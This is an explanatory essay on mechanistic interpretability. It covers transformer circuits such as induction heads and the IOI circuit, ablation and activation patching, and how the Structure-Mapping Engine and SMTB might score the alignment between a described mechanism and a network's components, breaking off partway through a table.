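# Matching a neural network's internal structure to a described mechanism

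## Networks, circuits and described mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so no programmer writes the procedure that the network carries out. Researchers have to work it out from the weights and the network's internal values, called activations.

Much of this work consists of matching parts of a network to a *described mechanism*, which is a hypothesis that names parts, their roles and the relations between them, without reference to any particular network. For example, one part might record which word came before, and another might use that record to continue a repeated phrase. The network has hundreds or thousands of internal parts, and the researcher tries to find out which of them, if any, does each job in the description, and how good the fit is. The answer takes the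 form of a *mapping*, which assigns the parts and relations of the description to parts and relations of the network.

### The computation graph of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs, at each position, a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Every position carries a vector, the *residual stream*, which starts out as a numerical encoding of the token there. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of a layer as follows, with h for the stream and a normalisation step left out:

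h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. A late part of the network can therefore take its input directly from a much earlier part.

An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel, which move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot products of one position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and rescales them into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a position when the weight there is large. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework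 for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that a head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

An earlier attention head's output can enter a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

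A network's *computation graph* has the terms in the network's calculation as its nodes, and its edges show which term feeds which. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher treats as a unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a direction in activation space. A *circuit* is a subgraph that someone claims produces a given behaviour. A component's *role* is what it does in the circuit, such as copying the attended name to the output. A *relation* is a dependence between components, such as one head's output entering another head's keys.

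Choosing which units to treat as a network's parts involves an assumption about how the network is organized. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the 144 heads are a convenient choice. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. Where this is so, a mapping from roles to heads starts with the wrong units.

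### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the component's activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set while preserving what is constant. Researchers can also test a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with that of the intact network.

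Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. If the saved activations come from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead, the same procedure locates the components that track language.

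The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose component C gives the right output only when both A and B do. Restoring A alone then has no effect, because B still has its corrupted value, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone changes nothing. In both cases, one of the patches leaves the output unchanged even though A carries relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, therefore oversimplifies when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere.

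Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which replaces activations only along the route from one component to another. It therefore tests the connection between two components, whereas ordinary patching tests a single component.

### The induction circuit

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit continues repeated sequences by raising the logit of [B] after [A][B] … [A].

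This takes two heads in different layers. At every position, a *previous-token head* attends one step back and writes information about the token there, so B's position holds a record that A came before it. When A appears again, an *induction head* in a later layer forms its query from A. The query matches the key at B's position because that key includes the record. The induction head then attends to B and copies it.

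The described mechanism therefore has two parts, a previous-token head and an induction head, and one relation between them, K-composition. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer, since heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of a synthetic version of the task, supports this order. At training step 120, no head showed either attention pattern. By step 200, as the loss dropped, heads in the first layer had become previous-token heads and heads in the second layer had become induction heads. Single-layer models failed the task.

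For larger networks, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) switched to a behavioural definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, because analysing weights gets much harder once a model is large and has MLPs. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). This is easy to measure, but it tests only one of the mechanism's two heads and not the connection between them. A head can pass without anyone having found the previous-token head that feeds it, and there might not be one. Elhage and colleagues noted that a different algorithm, which works on positions, can also implement induction in models whose position encodings are available in the residual stream.

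*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides some evidence on the relation itself. It ablated eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three larger models and measured how often the top prediction continued a synthetic repeated sequence. In Pythia 1B, the rate fell from 4.05% to zero, while ablating a matched random set of heads resulted in a rate of 4.40%. The other two models provide weaker support because OLMo 1B started at only 1%, and in OLMoE the random ablation alone cut the rate from 4.8% to 1.3%.

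The description has also changed since 2021. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the textbook version, strict matching and counting, is an idealised limiting case, which the circuit reaches when its attention weights are large. With smaller weights, the same two layers implement something closer to the smoothed word-sequence statistics of older language models.

### The IOI circuit

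The second standard example, also early but much more elaborate, is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A three-step algorithm is enough to solve the task: find all the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

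Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes implement it. In the table, S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of the subject (John), IO is the indirect object (Mary), and END is the final position.

| Class of heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | token after S1 | S1 | copies information about the subject one step forward |
| Duplicate-token | S2 | S1 | writes the position of the earlier occurrence |
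| Induction | S2 | token after S1 | writes a pointer to S1 and a signal that the name repeats |
| S-inhibition | END | S2 | lowers the name movers' attention to S1 and S2, through their queries |
| Name mover | END | earlier names, mostly IO | copies the attended name to the output |
| Negative name mover | END | earlier names, mostly IO | lowers the logit of the attended name |
| Backup name mover | END | varies by head | moves names only after ablation of the name movers |

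Even here, the heads do not map one to one onto the three steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads do the same job in different ways, and the negative and backup heads match none of the steps.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching from each head to the logits to identify the three heads that raise the logit difference most. To check that these heads copy, they passed name tokens through the heads' value and output matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that feed into the queries of those three, found four S-inhibition heads, and traced back another step from those.

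With all other attention heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This figure somewhat overstates how well the circuit matches the model. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and compared the resulting logit differences. These were close for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The analysis also does not cover MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed.

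Models that can do the same task don't always use the same circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites work finding that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), while the Pythia models share a different one.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Sun and Toneva describe a bottom-up route, which isolates a circuit and then interprets its components, as in tracing heads back from the output and then naming them. Their top-down route starts with a candidate algorithm and tries to align it with the network. Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles. Usage of the word "mechanistic" varies, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, reserve it for bottom-up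 work.

Researchers can set up the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem, but interpreting the resulting subgraph usually takes a lot of manual effort. Top-down alignment is easier to automate and to make statistically rigorous, but it only tests candidates that somebody thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries, whereas the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a top-down search for carrying would have missed it. Sun and Toneva warn that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but does not guarantee that the network runs that algorithm.

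In practice, the two routes inform each other. Bottom-up work on toy models produced a description of the induction circuit, and researchers now use it to look for the circuit in new networks, so they need a standard for what counts as finding it.

### Parts, relations and interventions

A single "fit" score can conflate three questions: whether the parts correspond, whether the relations correspond, and whether the mapping predicts the effects of intervening on the network.

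The induction heads in the IOI circuit show that a component can match a described mechanism but play a different role in a particular behaviour. Two of these heads pass both of Olsson and colleagues' tests on repeated random tokens. In the IOI task, however, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the subject's position, rather than to predict the next token.

A network can contain the parts a mechanism describes but connect them differently. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions and can use context on both sides. In these models too, heads that attend to a neighbouring token feed heads that match and copy. But the neighbour head feeds the queries as well as the keys, because the position to fill holds only a mask, with no visible token from which to build a query. A score that counted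 heads with the expected attention patterns would show a full match. Structure mapping, which aligns two systems by their shared relations, can detect the difference if the description specifies which input the neighbour head feeds. Ordinary patching can also miss differences in how components are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, it affects the output directly, and the second component amplifies or dampens the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, so path patching is needed to distinguish them.

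A description can also name real parts and relations yet predict the effects of interventions badly. For example, a description that lists the name movers but not their backups implies that removing the name movers would ruin performance, but removing them reduced it by only 5%.

A wrong mapping can also produce correct predictions. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* selected two non-overlapping sets of heads, one for attending to the previous token and one for induction. Ablating either set drove the induction score to near zero, so a researcher who had swapped the two roles would still have predicted both results correctly. Catching that mistake takes an intervention that changes what a component carries instead of deleting it, and causal abstraction builds on this kind of test.

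## How structure mapping aligns and scores two descriptions

Structure mapping is a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. According to the theory, people understand an analogy by matching the relations within one system to the relations within another, even when the objects look nothing alike. The better understood system is the *base* and the other is the *target*. An interpretability researcher using the theory would take the described mechanism as the base and the network as the target.

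*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes SME, a program based on the theory. SME takes two written descriptions, finds consistent mappings between them and scores each one. The paper's running example explains heat flow by comparing it to water flow. Water runs from a beaker through a pipe to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. Heat passes from hot coffee along a metal bar to an ice cube. The learner knows that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube and that heat flows between them, but has not connected the two facts.

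| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the pressure difference, the flow) | no counterpart |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | no counterpart |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

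The words in capitals are predicates, and the items in brackets are their arguments. LIQUID is an *attribute*, a property of one object. FLOW and GREATER are *relations*, which link two or more things. PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE are *functions*, which pick out a quantity belonging to an object. CAUSE is a *higher-order relation*, because its arguments are whole statements.

### The four constraints

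*Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the constraints in their current form. *One-to-one correspondence* means each item in the base matches at most one item in the target, and vice versa. If the coffee corresponds to the beaker, it can't also correspond to the water.

*Parallel connectivity* means that if two statements correspond, their arguments correspond too. Once FLOW matches FLOW, the beaker must correspond to the coffee, the vial to the ice cube, the water to the heat and the pipe to the bar. Together with one-to-one correspondence, this rules out matching the water to the coffee, even though both are liquids with flat tops.

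*Tiered identicality* concerns the predicates. By default, a relation can match only the same relation, so GREATER can match GREATER but not FLOW. Functions are less restricted. PRESSURE can match TEMPERATURE because the matching inequalities that contain them require it. Users can relax the default so that different relations match if they share a close common category. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give the example of Fido racing around after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texting Fred, which are both kinds of pursuit. The default is strict because two descriptions can have the same structure and still make no sense together. The drawback is that a mapping depends on vocabulary. A description that uses EXCEEDS would not match one that uses GREATER until someone translated both into common terms.

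*Systematicity* is a preference, among consistent mappings, for those that align whole systems of connected relations, especially systems held together by higher-order relations such as CAUSE. In the water description, CAUSE connects the pressure difference to the flow, but the difference in diameter is an isolated fact, so the preferred mapping matches pressure with temperature and leaves the diameters out. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that diameter would be included in an analogy about specific heat, because a container's diameter affects how much it can hold.

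### From local matches to a mapping

SME works in three stages, and in the first it ignores consistency. It pairs every statement in the base with every statement in the target that has the same predicate, then pairs their arguments. In the example, this produces 14 local matches. The single inequality in the target matches both inequalities in the base, so SME matches TEMPERATURE with both PRESSURE and DIAMETER. It also matches water with heat, through FLOW, and with coffee, through LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. Many possible pairs, such as heat and the beaker, never arise because no matching statements put them in the same position.

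In the second stage, SME assembles local matches into *kernels*, small mappings that satisfy one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. It discards any match whose arguments don't match and records which of the remaining matches exclude each other. It then starts from each match that is not an argument of any other match and collects all the matches below it. For instance, the kernel that starts from the match between the pressure and temperature inequalities also contains two matches of PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE, the match of beaker with coffee, and the match of vial with ice cube.

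At this stage, the flow match is equally compatible with the pressure match and the diameter match, since all three pair the beaker with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube. The 1989 program grouped the flow match with the pressure match because CAUSE contains both flow and pressure in the base, even though the target has no CAUSE to match. This grouping decided the example, because the diameter mapping could no longer use the flow match.

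The third stage merges kernels into complete mappings. Current versions of SME do this greedily, starting with the highest-scoring kernel and repeatedly adding the next highest that is consistent with those already chosen. In Gentner and Forbus's version of the example, the kernel with the pressure difference and the flow scores 0.98, the diameter kernel scores 0.02, and the kernel that matches two liquids scores 0.0004. SME can't add either of the lower two to the first, because the diameter kernel would make the temperatures correspond to two different things in the base, and the liquid kernel would do the same to the coffee.

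### Candidate inferences

A mapping can also suggest a new statement about the target, called a *candidate inference*. SME finds statements in the base that have no counterpart in the target but contain statements that do, and rewrites them with the corresponding items from the target. Here, the CAUSE statement is unmatched but contains the matched pressure difference and flow. Substituting their counterparts gives CAUSE(the temperature difference, the heat flow), meaning that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

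SME projects only some of the leftover statements. It does not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because the diameter inequality contains none of the statements the mapping matched. But if the target lacked the FLOW statement, SME would project both the flow and its cause, and would have to create placeholders for the missing heat and bar. Forbus and colleagues read such a placeholder as "something like" the original object, and cite caloric, the heat fluid that scientists once believed in, as an entity that people conjectured in this way.

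As that history shows, a candidate inference may well be false. SME checks inferences only weakly. For example, it drops the inference that a planet is heavier than the sun if the target already contains the opposite. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, gives broader criteria. An inference must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is known about the target, and should be relevant if the person has a goal in mind. SME also doesn't distinguish a relation that the target lacks from one that nobody has recorded yet. Both are missing from the target's description, so SME projects both.

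### The structural evaluation score

SME scores a mapping by adding up the scores of its local matches. The 1989 program treated these scores as amounts of evidence between 0 and 1. A match between two statements with the same predicate received 0.5, and further rules could add to that. Each match then passed 80% of its score down to the matches between its arguments, a process Falkenhainer and colleagues called trickle-down. The program combined two sources of evidence for a match, a and b, as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

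In the example, the inequality match scored 0.65 and the flow match 0.79. The match between pipe and bar had support only from the flow match, so it scored 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. The match scores total 5.99 for the pressure mapping, compared with 3.94 for the diameter mapping and 2.44 for the mapping of water to coffee.

The 2.05 gap between 5.99 and 3.94 comes entirely from the flow match, water–heat and pipe–bar, which SME had assigned to the pressure mapping in the second stage. Trickle-down does not explain the gap, because both mappings contain an inequality worth 0.65, two function matches worth 0.712 each, and the same matches for beaker and vial. The scoring also double counts some evidence. The match between beaker and coffee scores about 0.93, which requires combined evidence from the pressure, diameter and flow matches. Each mapping therefore gets credit from an inequality match that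 it excludes.

The same year, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *Structural Evaluation of Analogies*, tested the scoring rule against human judgments and found a simpler one that did better:

W(m) = min(1, w(m) + t · Σ W(p))

Here w(m) is a small starting score that a match m receives if its predicates are identical, and the sum runs over the matches p that have m as an argument. The factor t controls how much of each p's score is passed down to m. The structural evaluation score of a mapping is the sum of W(m) over all its matches.

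The human data came from experiments in which people read pairs of stories and judged how sound inferences from one story to the other would be. They rated pairs with the same relational structure as sounder than pairs with only similar surface details. Forbus and Gentner encoded three sets of stories and ran SME with hundreds of parameter settings to see which settings gave the same ordering in all three sets. They also varied the amount of surface detail in the descriptions, because they suspected that human memories hold far more of it than researchers' hand-written descriptions do.

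The original way of combining evidence worked only when relations dominated the descriptions. When there were more surface details, their many small matches outweighed the relational ones. The new rule could reproduce the human ordering for every kind of description. It did so at every setting tested with w between 0.001 and 0.01 for relations and between 0.0001 and 0.01 for functions, and t between 4 and 16, but it failed when t was 1 or less. A matched relation thus has to pass on several times its own score, whereas in the original program it passed on 80%. However, three sets of stories is a small basis for choosing constants, and the test used only the order of the scores, not their size.

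The table shows how strongly this rule favours nesting by comparing the scores with and without the missing CAUSE statement added to the target description. The scores use w = 0.01 and t = 4, and the diameters are left out of the base.

| Match | CAUSE missing from target | CAUSE present in target |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE with CAUSE | none | 0.01 |
| Pressure inequality with temperature inequality | 0.01 | 0.05 |
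| FLOW with FLOW | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| PRESSURE with TEMPERATURE (two matches) | 0.04 each | 0.20 each |
| Beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube | 0.20 each | 1.00 each |
| Water with heat, pipe with bar | 0.04 each | 0.20 each |
| Whole mapping | 0.58 | 2.91 |

Adding one matched relation multiplies the total score by five, even though the objects and every other statement stay the same. Most of the increase is in the scores of the object matches, which receive weight passed down through several levels. Beaker–coffee and vial–ice cube have reached the maximum of 1, so another level of nesting could not raise their scores. Forbus and Gentner noted that any ceiling of this kind makes very deep structures hard to tell apart.

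The score is a sum, so it also tends to grow with the size of the descriptions. It can rank several mappings between the same two descriptions, but a raw score of 3 has no fixed meaning. Forbus and colleagues describe a model of geometric analogy problems that normalises the score for this reason.

### What greedy merging gives up

The first versions of SME built every maximal consistent mapping, which guaranteed that the best one was among them. But the number of possibilities grows too fast for this to work on large descriptions, since there are n! ways to pair n items in one description with n items in another, or about 3.6 million for 10 items and more than 10¹⁸ for 20. Choosing the best partner for each item separately doesn't work either, because a pairing may add little to the score until several others are in place. Gentner and Forbus describe analogical mapping as a case of graph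 matching, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively with size.

Matching is hardest when descriptions are flat and repeat the same predicate many times. If every statement has the form P(x), any statement in the base can match any statement in the target, and nothing narrows the choice. Deep descriptions with varied predicates are much easier to match, since most pairs fail at the first stage and the remaining pairs group into large blocks.

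Greedy merging avoids a combinatorial explosion. Forbus and colleagues give its worst-case running time as O(n² log n), where n is the number of items in the base or target. By default, SME returns up to three mappings and drops any that score less than 80% of the best mapping's score.

Greedy merging is not guaranteed to find the best mapping. Suppose kernel A scores 10, kernels B and C score 7 each, and A conflicts with both of them while B and C are compatible. Greedy merging takes A and stops at 10, although B and C together would score 14. Restarting from B would find the better mapping, which is one reason to produce several mappings. With dozens of interlocking kernels, though, a few restarts cover only a small part of the possibilities. Without a stronger search to compare against, it was hard to say how far greedy merging falls short of the best mapping in practice.

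### SMTB

Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, provide such a comparison. Their algorithm, Structure-Mapping with Tight Bounds, keeps one-to-one correspondence but builds the mapping one item at a time instead of kernel by kernel. It treats statements as items too, so "the beaker corresponds to the coffee" and "this inequality corresponds to that one" are both single assignments. The aim is to maximise

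S(M) = Σᵢ e(i, M(i)) + Σₖ C(M, k) φₖ

M(i) is the target item that mapping M assigns to base item i, and e is a weight for that pair of items. Each k is a possible match between two statements, with a weight φₖ. C(M, k) is 1 if the mapping is consistent with match k and 0 if not. In the default setting, a match between two inequalities counts only if the mapping pairs the inequalities themselves and both of their arguments. Matches pass no weight down to the matches nested inside them, so a nested relation gets no bonus for being nested.

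It is hard to choose an assignment before knowing which statement matches it will complete. A simple estimate splits each φₖ equally among the assignments it needs, then adds up all the shares a candidate assignment could receive. This estimate is never too low, but it can be far too high. In the water and heat example, it gives 2.00 to water–coffee and 1.67 to the correct assignments, so a greedy search would start with the wrong pair.

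SMTB tightens the estimate by looking one step ahead. Weitekamp and MacLellan illustrate this with two candidate partners for the same item. The first could take part in four statement matches whose shares add up to 4/3, but at most two of the four can hold in any one-to-one mapping, so only 2/3 is attainable. The second candidate's shares add up to 1, and its matches don't conflict. The first candidate therefore scores higher than the second under the simple estimate but lower under the tighter one.

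For each candidate assignment, SMTB makes a table D of the other assignments that its statement matches would require, with base items u as rows and target items v as columns. Each cell holds the weight that depends on pairing u with v. Since u can have only one partner, it can contribute no more than the largest cell in its row, and the same goes for each v and its column. The bound is the smaller of the two totals:

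h = min(Σᵤ maxᵥ D(u, v), Σᵥ maxᵤ D(u, v))

SMTB takes the assignment with the highest value, updates the rest and repeats. It can also try several starting assignments, as SME does, or backtrack to a limited depth. An optional term favours items whose neighbourhoods are similar in both descriptions. This term follows connections between flat relations as well as nested ones.

With the weights that Weitekamp and MacLellan use for the water and heat example, this objective counts each assigned item as 1 and each matched statement as 2/3 for each assignment it needs. The pressure mapping has eight assignments and two matched statements, the inequality and the flow, for a total of 13.33. If the target contained CAUSE, matching it would raise the total to 16.33, an increase of 22%, whereas the same addition multiplied the score by five in the example with SME's rule.

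With these weights, the diameter mapping also scores 13.33, because it too has eight assignments, an inequality and the flow. The only reason to prefer the pressure mapping is the CAUSE statement in the base, which S(M) doesn't count because it has no counterpart in the target. Weitekamp and MacLellan's objective has no term that would lower the diameter mapping's score for blocking the causal inference, though they say it "may have a lower score" for that reason. A user who cares about candidate inferences would have to compare them separately.

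### SMTB against SME on 5,845 pairs

Weitekamp and MacLellan ran both programs on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier SME research. They checked that both programs started from identical local matches, and they scored every mapping under both objectives. For SME's score, they first removed any assignments that SME's kernels would forbid, so that SMTB could not gain from looser rules. These results are for a version of SMTB that uses the neighbourhood term and, like SME, tries three starting assignments.

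| Source of the descriptions | Pairs | Gain over SME, SMTB's objective | Gain over SME, SME's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics exam problems | 1,137 | 48.5% | 41.9% |
| Geometric analogies | 873 | 0.8% | −0.9% |
| Moral dilemmas | 420 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Odd-one-out images | 3,411 | 0.5% | −1.1% |
| Thermodynamics problems | 4 | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| All | 5,845 | 22.6% | 16.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the physics problems, which have large, deeply nested descriptions. The average gain across the five groups, weighted by number of pairs, would be only about 10% on SMTB's objective, so the overall figure must give more weight to large problems. The two programs are almost equal on small problems, because most of the geometric and odd-one-out pairs have only two or three objects to match and greedy merging has few chances to go wrong.

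The physics result is still strong evidence that greedy merging can miss better mappings, because SMTB found mappings that were 42% better by SME's own standard. On those problems, SMTB matched an average of 23.0 statements, compared with 13.3 for SME. Even a standard solver that maximized the total of the simple estimates, ignoring how assignments affect each other, did better than SME and only slightly worse than SMTB. A low SME score on a large problem may therefore mean that the search missed a good mapping.

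SMTB was also faster, taking about 8.5 seconds for the whole corpus with three starting assignments, compared with 71 seconds for SME. But SMTB is written in C++ and SME in Common Lisp, so part of the difference could come from the implementation.

### Should nested relations count for more?

Weitekamp and MacLellan argue against relying on nesting to score matches, because many useful descriptions have none. For example, a family tree made entirely of PARENT statements has plenty of relational structure, because the statements share people, but no statement contains another. Each SME kernel then shrinks to a single match, and the score doesn't indicate which match to build on.

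They also regard nesting as partly an accident of notation. In predicate logic, a statement is "higher" than another only if it contains the other, so FATHER(fred, pops) is at the same level as PARENT(fred, pops) and IS-MAN(pops), although it follows from the two together. If two objects refer to each other, neither is higher. Falkenhainer and colleagues had already observed a related problem, which is that SME handles RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED differently even though they are logically equivalent. Someone who writes the descriptions can thus change the score without changing the descriptions' meaning.

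One example comes from a program that learns algebra by comparing successive lines of a worked solution, here 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9. Both lines have the form EQUAL(left side, right side). A useful mapping would match the two EQUAL statements and pair 3² with 9, because both are on the right. That pairing shows what changed between the lines. SME matches 4x + 1 with 4x + 1 but cannot match the EQUAL statements, because a kernel's arguments must match at every level, and the 3 and the 2 in 3² have no counterparts in the second line. SMTB can pair the two right-hand sides and keep the match between the EQUAL statements.

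This is a good argument against all-or-nothing matching but a weaker one against a bonus for nesting, since one could let EQUAL match despite the missing parts and still give extra weight to nested relations. The looser matching also violates parallel connectivity in places. Weitekamp and MacLellan consider the two compatible, which is true for the arguments of EQUAL but not one level down, where 3² corresponds to 9 and the arguments of 3² correspond to nothing. Forbus and colleagues want the constraint to hold throughout because it keeps candidate inferences well defined by giving every item that an inference mentions one clear substitute.

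The argument for systematicity is that analogies are meant to support conclusions about the target, which a list of separate matches can't do. When a matched system has a missing piece, the match suggests what that piece might be. In the heat example, the only inference came from CAUSE. People also seem to reason this way. Forbus and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people preferred analogies that shared higher-order relations to otherwise identical matches that didn't. In other experiments, people projected facts connected to the shared system, and they drew inferences from the more systematic case to the less systematic one. Falkenhainer and colleagues describe a study in which a systematic base helped eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, with difficult mappings.

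These findings support a preference for connected systems. It is less clear whether they support a preference for nesting, because adding a higher-order relation makes a system both deeper and better connected. Weitekamp and MacLellan suggest experiments that would separate the two. In 1989, Forbus and Gentner thought connection was a better sign of a coherent analogy than depth. They tried an alternative rule that gave each match extra weight according to its order (the number of levels of structure below it), but it failed to reproduce human judgments when surface details dominated. They preferred trickle-down partly because it responds directly to connections. But it responds only to connections from a statement to its arguments, so two flat relations that share an object do not strengthen each other.

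Extra weight seems justified when the nested relation represents a real dependence, such as a cause, but is hard to justify when it only reflects how someone wrote the description. Neither SME nor SMTB can distinguish these cases using the notation alone.

### Aligning first or projecting first

SME and SMTB align the two descriptions before drawing any inference. Gentner and Forbus contrast this with LISA and DORA, two models of analogy that first select a structure in one description and then project it onto the other. Selecting first keeps the search small, but aligning first can reveal a common structure that nobody was looking for.

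Gentner and Forbus, who have a stake in SME, support comparing before projecting with an experiment on metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers" and their reversals, such as "Some bulldozers are salesmen." When participants had to respond within 500 milliseconds, they found both orders equally comprehensible, though they rejected scrambled sentences. By 1,600 milliseconds, they strongly preferred the normal order. These results fit an early comparison that works the same in both directions, followed by projection in one direction. If people began by projecting the qualities of bulldozers onto salesmen, we would expect them to prefer the normal order from the start. But the experiment is about how people process analogies, and an engineer could still have good reasons to project first. For instance, a researcher who starts from a described mechanism has already chosen the structure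 to look for.

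## Applying structure mapping to a network

No published study appears to have run SME on the internals of a trained network, although several have combined analogy and neural networks. *Neural Analogical Matching* (2020) trained a network to produce analogies consistent with structure-mapping theory. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies the analogies that transformers make, and *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) used SME to make sense of observations. Gentner and Forbus mention vision networks that supply the input for an SME-based program, and a version of SME that uses vector embeddings in its scoring. None of these takes a network's own components as the target of the analogy. Aljaafari's *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (2026) comes closer by learning logical signatures of circuits, but it uses a different kind of program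 from SME.

Both parts of the procedure exist. Circuit researchers measure how components depend on each other, and SME can align any two descriptions written in a suitable form. The two have not been tested together, so the best available evidence is constructed examples and the known behaviour of each part.

### Turning a network into statements

According to *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998), SME assumes only that each statement in its input has an identifiable predicate and that one can tell which argument plays which part. A network's computation graph can easily meet these requirements. Components such as heads and MLP layers, and an output such as the logit of one token, become the objects, and the dependences between them become the relations.

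Deciding which relations to assert is harder. Every head can in principle affect the queries, keys and values of every head in a later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs of heads, which give 28,512 possible statements when queries, keys and values are counted separately. If a researcher asserted them all, a description in which one head feeds another would match in thousands of places. The researcher therefore needs a measurement for each kind of relation and a threshold above which to assert it. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which recommends borrowing graph methods from neuroscience, similarly argues that those methods are meaningful only if researchers first specify a "transformer graph contract".

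*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows one way to measure edges. It treats a two-layer transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input representation, the two attention layers, the two MLP layers and the final readout, with separate queries, keys and values for each attention layer. The experimenters mean-ablated one edge at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This and other measurements revealed four sparse circuits, including the induction circuit.

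An edge into the second layer's keys that passes this test is a good candidate for a feeds-key statement. However, the study measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because it is never negative, it shows that an edge matters but not whether the edge makes a particular token more or less likely. To claim that a head raises or suppresses an output, the researcher has to choose a logit and record whether it rises or falls.

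The table lists the relations that a description of induction needs and a measurement that could justify each. A head's direct contribution to a logit is the part of its effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. Researchers can calculate it separately because the residual stream is a sum, apart from the final normalisation.

| Statement | Measurement | What it leaves open |
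|---|---|---|
| feeds-key(X, Y) | Replace X's contribution to Y's keys with its average, leave all other routes intact, and check whether Y attends elsewhere | What information X supplies |
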